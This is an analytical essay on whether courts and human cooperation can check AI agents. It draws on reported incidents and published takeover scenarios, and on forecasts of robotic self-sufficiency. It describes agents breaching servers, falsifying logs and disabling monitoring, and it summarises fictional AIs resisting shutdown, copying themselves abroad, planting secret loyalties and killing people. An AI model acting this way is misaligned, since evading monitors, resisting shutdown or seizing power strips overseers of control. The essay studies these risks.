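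Courts and legislatures have also tried to stop companies from using an AI's independence as a defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) lists it among the laws that companies deploying agents now have to consider.

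This approach works less well when no one is in charge. Tornado Cash, a non-AI service for concealing the source of cryptocurrency, runs partly on programs that nobody can alter or withdraw. In November 2024 an American appeals court held that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on those programs as property, because nobody could own or control them. A jury still convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but the conviction did not switch off the programs. Courts might be in the same position with an AI that had copied itself to computers around the world.

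OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents in the July attack. Anybody can keep a copy of an open-source model, so its developer could not quarantine it as OpenAI did. Courts would have to pursue each operator, or the companies that rented out the computers.

### Who could reach the switch

These incidents partly support the first position. Agents without title still spent money, diverted processors or entered servers. Some recognised that they were acting without authorisation and carried on. Legal proceedings began weeks or months later, when the agents no longer had access.

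However, all these agents ran on computers that somebody else could switch off, and none kept control for long. Hugging Face ended the part of the attack that affected it by cutting access, and OpenAI later stopped the runs. Neither had to wait for a judge or persuade a reluctant employee. The outcome shows that people still had practical control. A case in which staff stopped helping an AI because of a ruling would support the second position more strongly. Legal recognition probably made the response easier, since nobody disputed that Hugging Face was entitled to lock the agents out.

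Using the switch also depended on somebody noticing what the agents were doing. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that system was not running on those tests. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command. These were small trials aimed at an automated scorer rather than people, and METR may have missed others. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, a disclosure Bonta cites in his suit.

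The same records are the law's main source of evidence. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release its logs, and in a letter of 2 September he complained that it had not (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but the order is of little use if an agent has already rewritten them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, and it eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic. Automatic shutdown would be faster than waiting for an engineer, but would leave the decision to software, which these agents have shown they can tamper with.

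## Takeover scenarios and the human help they assume

People could still switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Several writers have described how an AI, or a person using AI, might make that impossible. Their scenarios are arguments told as stories, so they can show which steps a takeover might need but not how likely it is. Detail makes a story more convincing, but each added step is another that could fail. A plan with eight steps that each succeed 90% of the time would work only 43% of the time. If the AI could try two independent methods at each step, each with a 90% chance of success, the plan would work 92% of the time, provided that a failed attempt did not alert anybody who could stop the next one.

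Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" was an influential early argument that AIs no smarter than people could win through sheer numbers. Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, reasoned that whoever could train one such system could also run hundreds of millions of copies. Because the AIs would have no bodies at first, he expected them to recruit human allies. Later scenarios describe more fully who those allies might be and why they would help.

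### Four routes to power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could use AI to seize power. A head of state might insist that the army's robots put presidential orders first. Or the chief executive of an AI company might have its systems make each new generation secretly loyal to the executive, including systems the army later buys. In one of the report's stories, the head of a government AI project builds secret loyalties into the country's drones and tanks, then sends robots to surround the White House. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that AIs with hidden aims of their own might help with a coup and later remove its leader.

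In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. In the ending where the race with China continues, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 advises the government and directs human workers as they build robot factories. It then makes a deal with its Chinese rival, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both. By late 2029 people realise they are obsolete, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

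Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer and gets 2,000 AI chips through theft, fraud or blackmail. It works as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people, bribes laboratory researchers and has a human intermediary put robots in a barn. It then causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, and every AI chip in the world goes to a version of Sable that designs the treatments. Robots replace the workers who die. Sable needs people until it later becomes superintelligent.

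*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control even if no AI plans a takeover. In its scenario, companies replace staff with AI because those that keep close human oversight lose business to those that do not. People lose wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. The change would be large because wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the harsher one, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

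| Scenario and step | Human help it needs | How it gets that help | Could a legal signal interrupt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup: a leader gets loyal AI into the army | Engineers, auditors and procurement officials | Formal authority, a crisis, or secrecy | Yes, if people know what they are installing |
| Coup: robots seize the capital | Little or none | Not needed | Only if the robots check whether orders are lawful |
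| AI 2027: Agent-4 stays in use | A majority of the committee | Fear of China and reassuring test results | Yes, a different vote would have stopped it |
| AI 2027: Agent-5 gains influence and factories | Officials who approve and workers who build | Good advice, favours and high pay | Yes, but the officials who could send it trust Agent-5 |
| AI 2027: Consensus-1 kills people | None | Not needed | No |
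| Sable: escape and fundraising | Customers, intermediaries and researchers | Deception, pay, bribes and blackmail | Only if someone traces the crimes to Sable |
| Sable: the pandemic | Doctors and data centre staff | They need its treatments | Probably not, because obeying it would cost lives |
| Gradual disempowerment: AI replaces staff | Managers, investors and lawmakers | Competition and lower costs | New laws could slow it, but nobody receives an order to refuse |
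| Gradual disempowerment: institutions stop serving people | Steadily less | Not needed by the end | Only if lawmakers still answer to people |

Every takeover scenario depends heavily on human help at the start and hardly at all by the end. A legal signal therefore has to come early, when the AI or its user has given people the least reason to object.

How much human help Sable needs is partly a storytelling choice. If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version. They could have had the developer tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped from the story's first chapter to the superintelligence of its last. Sable would then have needed few intermediaries, leaving little for a court to interrupt. Whether such a leap is possible depends on the technology,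 so evidence about human obedience can't settle it.

### The check that even dictators face

Dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to carry out their orders. Forethought argues that this spreads power through society, because these people can refuse. Their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been one of the main restraints on rulers. In established democracies, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so few people attempt a coup.

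The makers of an AI system that can do a soldier's job could train it to obey one person, even when given orders that a human soldier might be reluctant to follow. A leader with enough of these systems would not have to win over any officers or share power with them afterwards. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. Forethought adds that the new ruler could eventually replace even close allies, including the guards whose willing support Hume thought every tyrant needed.

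The leader would need to automate only part of the army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Robots making up 5% of an army could take the capital if they moved before the human units agreed on a response. A coup might therefore need far fewer machines than the 600 in the 1,000-post example, just enough to control the palace, the parliament and the communications between army bases.

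AI could also make soldiers it had not replaced more likely to go along with a coup. In another of Forethought's stories, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has wide support and is already complete. Officers who consult the adviser every day would probably find it more convincing than the radio broadcasts Singh studied.

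Forethought argues that an army could end up buying robots that obey one person, even though armies take the chain of command very seriously. A head of state often has a legitimate claim to command the army, and a threat of war could rush the purchase. The robots' instructions might also be unclear. In one of Forethought's examples, officials train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, although nobody decided that they should.

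Replacing soldiers with loyal machines also takes human help. Engineers first have to train the systems, auditors have to approve them and officials have to sign the contracts. Legal signals could still affect these people, but there are far fewer of them than soldiers, and most would see only part of the work. A chief executive who had already replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could have that AI do the rest, so the check that soldiers provide would be gone before any robot joined the army.

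An AI that wanted power would also need helpers it could trust. Agent-4 has to work out how to make Agent-5 loyal to it, and succeeds only because it has 300,000 fast copies working on research. Sable cannot at first improve itself without risking a change in its goals. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable instead builds a biomedical specialist "lobotomized so as to follow orders". If making loyal successors proved harder than in these scenarios, an AI might have to rely on human helpers for longer.

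### Robots that refuse illegal orders

Forethought proposes building the restraint into the machines. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. The army would divide command so that no one person controlled enough robots to seize power, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The army would also buy from several independent suppliers and fit an off switch that did not depend on the AI's own judgement. Contracts could help protect these rules, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself.

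If this worked, law would still matter after machines had replaced the people it used to influence, and it might even be more reliable. Unlike the payment clerk, a robot that put the law first would refuse to help even if the coup were almost certain to succeed, and bonuses or threats would not change that. Its refusal also would not depend on what it expected other robots to do.

A ruling would still have to reach the robot, and the robot would have to be able to tell it from a forgery. The robot would also have to stay as its makers built it, but a usurper who controlled the next software update could alter it. So the safeguard depends on people or institutions that can keep the usurper away from the training process.

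Buying from several suppliers partly addresses this problem. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of selling robots with a secret loyalty. If an army uses one supplier, there is a 10% chance that its whole robot force is disloyal. With three independent suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of them is disloyal rises to 27%. Since a few battalions can be enough for a coup, the loyal robots must be able and willing to stop the others. If all three suppliers used the same AI to write their software, one hidden loyalty could affect the whole force, and the chance that the whole force is disloyal might return to 10%. Forethought therefore recommends that the AI used to design the robots also come from several projects.

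AI 2027 shows how monitoring can fail when it isn't independent of the AI being monitored. OpenBrain uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to watch Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 are too weak to understand it, Agent-4 is on its side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

Developers would also have to decide whose reading of the law a robot should follow. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds a danger in each:

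- **The intentions of the people who wrote the rules.** This gives the authors too much power, since they may have had intentions that no other reader could detect.
- **The predicted judgment of a court or committee.** The committee could then stage a coup. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but robots trained to defer to it would obey.
- **The AI's own reading of the text.** A clever lawyer might find a loophole that nobody had intended.

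It suggests that a system might instead predict what a court acting in good faith would say, though this is hard to define. Its firmest advice is to search for as many strange cases as possible before anyone deploys the robots.

Court rulings on past coups make the problem look worse than Forethought suggests. A system that accurately predicted Pakistan's Supreme Court in October 1958 would have predicted *Dosso* and accepted the coup. A system trained on the cases Mahmud collected would predict that judges will validate almost any usurper still in office. Robots trained to follow German law in 1933 would have had to treat the Enabling Act as valid unless they could take into account the arrests that preceded the vote. In South Korea, robots might have treated the president's declaration as lawful until the National Assembly voted against it, and could have kept out the lawmakers who needed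 to cast that vote.

Law-following robots would probably be most useful against a blatant breach, such as an order to fire on parliament, but they would be much less useful against someone who had changed the law first. Forethought also notes that some important steps towards a coup may not be illegal, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, so the system's rules would have to ban that separately.

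### A takeover without a visible breach

Agent-5 could probably stage an open coup in December 2027, but people might still "pull the plug", so it prefers to work within the existing political system. It trades favours, gives officials better advice than anyone else can, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. It asks permission for major decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. Governments waive red tape in the zones where its factories stand. In early 2030 its successor gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and a few months later it kills them.

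A modified version of the data centre case shows why a court would have little to rule on. Suppose the company hires the AI to manage the building. The board lets it pay the bills, then choose the suppliers, then hire the guards and draft the budget. Each decision is legally valid and saves money. After three years, nobody at the company could run the building without the AI, and the directors seek its advice on whether to replace it.

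The company still owns everything and could dismiss the AI at any time. A court would enforce the dismissal, but only the company can ask it to, and the company is satisfied with the AI. A technician who wonders whether the AI's instructions are lawful can confirm in the contract that they are. The AI has no legal recognition of its own and does not need any, because it relies on the company's.

This case supports the claim that people respond to legal signals, but here the signals keep them at work. Lawful authority gets the AI more willing help than force could. The technician in the data centre is in much the same position as German officials in 1933, except that the officials could see the government arresting its opponents and the technician can see nothing comparable.

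AI 2027 says that its plot does not depend on superhuman persuasion and would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems to understate what the plot requires. Ordinary lobbyists face rivals and often lose, whereas Agent-5 has to persuade, distract or ignore opposition parties, courts, regional governments and foreign states to succeed. California sued OpenAI without waiting for Washington, and in a country with many independent authorities, a legal signal could come from many places. Agent-5 does have an advantage that lobbyists lack, because the officials deciding whether to trust it also rely on it for information.

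AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. Human workers are still building Agent-5's factories throughout 2028, and people do not realise that they are obsolete until late 2029. For about two years, then, the AI still uses human workers and officials still hold every formal power, but nobody with authority wants to order the AI shut down. If that is realistic, the law could stop restraining an AI well before machines can replace its human helpers.

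Gradual disempowerment may not even involve a plotter who could be exposed. People could keep their shares, votes and land titles while AI systems made nearly all the decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because companies that dismissed most of the workers who buy their products might struggle to sell anything, and unrest could disrupt the supply of chips and electricity. Such a crisis would slow the process and give lawmakers a visible reason to act, though by then they might depend on taxes from AI companies.

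Lawmakers could try to create a visible breach. A legal limit on how many military robots one person may command would work like the constitution in Weingast's model, because exceeding it would be an offence even before the robots were used. Forethought also wants AI companies to review usage records across many sessions, since a single step towards a coup can look like ordinary lobbying. But a government can waive its own limits. In AI 2027, the US and Chinese governments both do this for factories because each fears that the other will get ahead.

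### A public breach while people hold the key posts

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project's January 2026 revision of AI 2027, Steven Veld gives OpenBrain two close American competitors and has Agent-4 resist when people try to shut it down. Kokotajlo admits in an accompanying comment that the more hopeful ending of the original AI 2027 was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" once people decide to shut it down.

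In Veld's version, the public is already angry because a rival company's AI removed a safety check from hospital software and four patients died. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the press a memo about Agent-4. The president orders Agent-4 and a competitor's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has altered its own records, so the results are unclear, but the White House concludes that it is probably misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy, and the company obeys.

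The order works because the people who run OpenBrain's computers answer to American law and can still turn them off. Obeying it also does the country fairly little harm, since Elara-3 is available as a substitute. Without a substitute, the president might have hesitated, as the committee in AI 2027 did when it feared losing the race to China.

But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy. It later moves more copies to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies, then publishes itself across the internet. It writes to leaders in several dozen countries and claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It promises that governments that run it can monitor it and switch it off. The United States threatens those governments with trade restrictions and offers countries that allow inspections a share of 15% of its AI computing power. More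 than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start using Agent-4. Many countries put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

The president's order has no authority over a technician in Delhi, whose own government has approved the system. Agent-4 survives with the help of other states, much as Rhodesia did. Its letters are also a bid for a kind of legal recognition. Agent-4 does not care about law, but government permission is the easiest way for it to get computers, weapons and staff. One state's refusal can be decisive only if other states join it before the AI has copies abroad.

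Agent-4 and its Chinese ally eventually estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they settle for a deal with Elara-3 that gives them three-quarters of outer space and leaves Earth alone. The public part of the deal is a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. People survive, but most governments do not know what they have agreed to. The early shutdown order helped turn a likely defeat into a compromise with large concessions.

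This outcome depends on favourable assumptions. Veld made the American government somewhat more competent than in AI 2027 and AI systems slightly easier to align. Kokotajlo thinks events move a bit too fast and end a bit too well, although he says similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs.

Others doubt that publicity would help much. In *Book Review*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says a reader might challenge the step in the Sable story where nobody works out what is happening in a way that causes a coordinated reaction. He expects that many people would suspect the truth, but that this would hardly change the ending. He compares this to leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades despite clear warnings because there was no definitive proof. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Sable chooses to cause cancers because it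 knows that people will turn to it for the cure. Even if a court proved that Sable caused the pandemic, hospitals might go on using it because they needed that cure.

These stories differ more in whether someone with authority tells particular people to do something they can still do than in how many people know. Veld's president gives such an order within weeks of the leak. Sable's victims get no such order before the only one left to give is to stop their own treatment.

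Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed acting before any breach. Its *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that each side can verify, a decade of cautious alignment work, and an effort to spread AI's power widely and keep the changes reversible. Yet only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Few people would have jobs they could refuse to do, even in this recommended future, so the treaty would have to rely on inspectors, rival governments and machines that nobody had secretly changed.

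## Estimates of when AI could do without people

In every takeover scenario, the AI or its user needs people at first and later does not. A court would have human helpers to address only during the first period, and forecasters' estimates of its length differ by decades. The estimates also don't show whether an AI that needed people would have to care what they wanted.

### What self-sufficiency requires

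In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting target because the term "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to be useful. Cotra's definition requires AIs to be able to survive and multiply without people. To survive, they would have to keep their existing machines working by running power stations, repairing the grid and replacing worn-out parts. To multiply, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Robots would have to do the physical work, including building and repairing other robots.

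When AI could do without people depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run a power station through robots would still need human staff if the station had no robots. Cotra expects missing equipment to delay self-sufficiency by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

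Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects it to take much longer for AI to be able to do without people. He and Cotra set out their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. His median estimate is fifty years.

Lee bases this partly on his experience writing about robots that seemed nearly ready. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches around a university campus. The robots worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they are still not widespread. Waymo's self-driving cars could handle about 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

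### Hands, repairs and chip plants

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots can replace people's hands, which have many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that the robots' software limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs much more useful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, provides some evidence for her view. It notes that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But it also reports that Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand, so Tesla evidently thinks that hands still matter.

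Durability may be a bigger obstacle. A human body can work for decades and heals from cuts, whereas Lee worries about robots that break down after a week. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted ten years, 100 million could be at work at any time. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, only about 190,000 could be.

Chip plants pose a different problem, because much of what their staff know is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies might already have trained AI on this knowledge because it was profitable, or that the AI might be good enough at learning to work it out by trial and error.

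Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate a chip plant. It would save thousands of salaries, but he doubts that the plant would run dramatically faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, cannot expand fast enough for its customers, and American plants struggle to find trained staff. Fortune (2026) reports that chip production cannot keep up with demand, and that a new factory may cost tens of billions of dollars. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate the work. The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, in mines and small component factories, where Cotra is counting on general-purpose robots to do jobs that nobody has automated individually.

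AI might also bypass ordinary robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some such technology, but thinks it could take decades to develop. If this route worked, counting robots would give little warning, because people could still be doing most of the world's physical work shortly before an AI stopped needing them.

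### Robots in use now

Cotra and Lee both want to track how many humanoid robots companies make. Denain and Rivière estimate that production reached about 16,000 in 2025 and had been doubling every six months. Shipment figures for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two global counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim that Chinese companies shipped more than 30,000. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

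Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. The number has risen rapidly, but few of the robots replace workers. Over 60% of them went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by Yang (2026) for the Chinese outlet DoNews. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots.

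Most factory automation still consists of specialised machines. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Even in Western Europe, manufacturers had only 267 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, or about one for every 37 people, according to the federation's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*.

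These figures fit Lee's expectation that specialised robots will do 95 to 99% of a job while a person brings the parts or repairs the machine. That could still greatly reduce the number of people an AI would need. If a supply chain employed 30 million people and machines took over 99% of their work, 300,000 people could run it at the same output.

### How fast industry could grow

Robot production could speed up if robots became useful enough to attract much more investment. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are reducers, gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would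 limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every suitable reducer were used in humanoids.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and largely leave out robots that build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) examines what could happen once AI takes over both. It expects three stages:

- **AI directs human workers.** Physical output might rise about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as well organised, while office workers who had lost their jobs would double the manual workforce.
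- **Robots replace the workers.** The number of robots might initially double in about a year.
- **Very small machines build things.** Doubling times might fall to days or weeks. Forethought bases this partly on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The one-year estimate comes from two rough calculations. In the first, American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so it would take around two years to reproduce itself. Running factories day and night under better direction might halve that time. In the second, a $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories for it would lengthen this to one to two years. Cheap AI labour might then shorten that to about one year.

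Growth could also accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought thinks the growth rate might double for every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled for every three, 1 million robots would become 1 billion in under five and a half years, compared with ten years if the number kept doubling once a year. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and warns that one slow-growing input could hold back overall growth. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

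Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion of them, so most of Lee's fifty years must come before that first humanoid exists. Forethought's calculation starts later, with robots already in mass production, so the two estimates of how long scaling up would take differ less than they appear to. For Cotra's ten-year forecast to come true through robots, a humanoid with the necessary abilities would probably have to be built within the next few years.

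### An AI that killed its suppliers

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that in anything like today's world, the AI would probably doom itself too, because nobody would run the power stations or make replacement parts. AI Impacts estimates that the chips last five to seven years, and the skills needed to replace them are spread among engineers around the world. The AI could not be confident of doing all this work without practice. People would notice it making chips or running its own grid more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its aims. It could try to persuade or enslave everyone with the right skills, but they are numerous and live in many countries.

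One objection is that the AI could scavenge. If it survived on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, the robots could collect more chips from houses and abandoned data centres and build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels last for decades, and well-cooled chips might last much longer than usual. With no competitors and plenty of time, the AI could eventually make chips by a slow, expensive method that no company would use today.

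The plan works only if each robot builds more than one working replacement before it wears out. If a robot lasted a year but took two years to build another, the population would shrink, and machines made from old car parts might be worse than the originals. The AI would also have to run on very few chips, since it could run out of salvaged ones if controlling a robot took thousands. The AI might survive by scavenging, but if it had long-term aims, it would have good reason to wait for better odds.

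Commenters on the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* point out that an AI able to kill everyone at once would probably have foreseen the problem and made itself independent of people first. One commenter expects that the least resource-intensive route to self-sufficiency would keep some people around, possibly for generations. The AI might not need to practise in secret. If companies automate chip plants and power stations for profit, as Cotra expects, the AI can learn the work openly as their contractor, and nobody will see it as preparation for a takeover.

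### Dependence without leverage

An AI that kept people alive because it needed their work might not have to listen to them. Cotra accepts that AIs might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved, but enslaved people could seldom use this as leverage because owners punished those who refused to work and restricted their movements and meetings. Workers have leverage only if they can jointly refuse to work and hold out for longer than it takes to replace them.

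Lee describes a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could become possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people do, but he doubts that people would put up with it. But Forethought treats similar equipment as an ordinary way to raise productivity. Many drivers and warehouse workers already take instructions from software, so people might start wearing the cameras for an employer they had chosen, years before any takeover. The test would be whether they took the equipment off when a court declared the AI's orders unlawful. By then the AI could see immediately who had stopped work, and workers who received one instruction at a time might not know what they were helping to build.

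The earpiece would also make workers easier to replace, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Suppose the AI needs 10 million people and anyone can do the work. The world has more than 3.5 billion workers, so if a ruling persuaded 99% of them to refuse, more than 35 million would remain, over three times as many as the AI needs. Specialists such as the transformer engineers would be harder to replace.

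Location also makes some workers harder to replace. Lee points out that if a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99% of a job, somebody has to be at that mine to do the rest. This gives a Chilean court some influence over an AI whose data centres are in Texas. Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain lists 109 stages, 32 of them chokepoints where one company, country or site controls most of the supply. Workers at a chokepoint could do a lot of damage if they all refused to work, although workers at different chokepoints might never hear of each other.

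To work, a strike also has to hurt the AI before the AI can train replacements. Data centres might lose power within days if grid operators stopped work, but existing chips could keep running for years without chip engineers, which might be long enough for an AI to learn the engineers' jobs. The engineers would have more immediate leverage if the AI were racing a rival and had to keep growing.

### From tens of millions of people to thousands

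Cotra would like to know how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, but nobody has mapped the whole supply chain and counted them. She also thinks AI could reach a stage where it had millions of robots and needed only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, because small jobs that require a person are scattered throughout the economy.

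This disagreement matters more for legal signals than the date of complete self-sufficiency does. Paying 1,000 people $10 million each would cost an AI $10 billion, which a large company could afford. Paying 30 million people the same amount would cost $300 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might get by with a few who are willing or can be coerced.

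| People the AI needs | What a public ruling could do | How the AI could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions, many of them skilled | Help strangers in many countries refuse together | Look like a lawful employer, because buying or guarding everyone would be too expensive |
| Tens of millions whom it can direct by earpiece | Persuade many to leave, without necessarily causing a shortage | Recruit other people |
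| Thousands of specialists | Give them a reason to stop, although they could agree on that privately | Pay them, threaten them or automate their work first |
| Thousands whom it can direct by earpiece | Very little | Replace anyone who refuses |

The number needed could also shrink unnoticed. The decline would not show up in Denain and Rivière's production figures, because an AI that could direct unskilled workers would need fewer experts even if nobody built another robot. Lee's own forecast implies that this form of dependence could arrive long before his fifty years were up.

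People would still have some influence when an AI first became self-sufficient. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the first stage "adequacy", when machines alone can produce at least some output in a given sector. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. If machines that had only just reached adequacy could produce 5% of normal output, an AI would lose the other 95% in a general strike. It could survive the strike but might still offer a great deal to end it. At supremacy in AI production, by contrast, Cotra expects every country to rely on an automated military and thinks AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

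Before then, she expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. During that time, a cautious AI might obey a court because it fears a strike it could survive. Workers might also keep obeying an AI they could stop, because they believe machines can already replace them.
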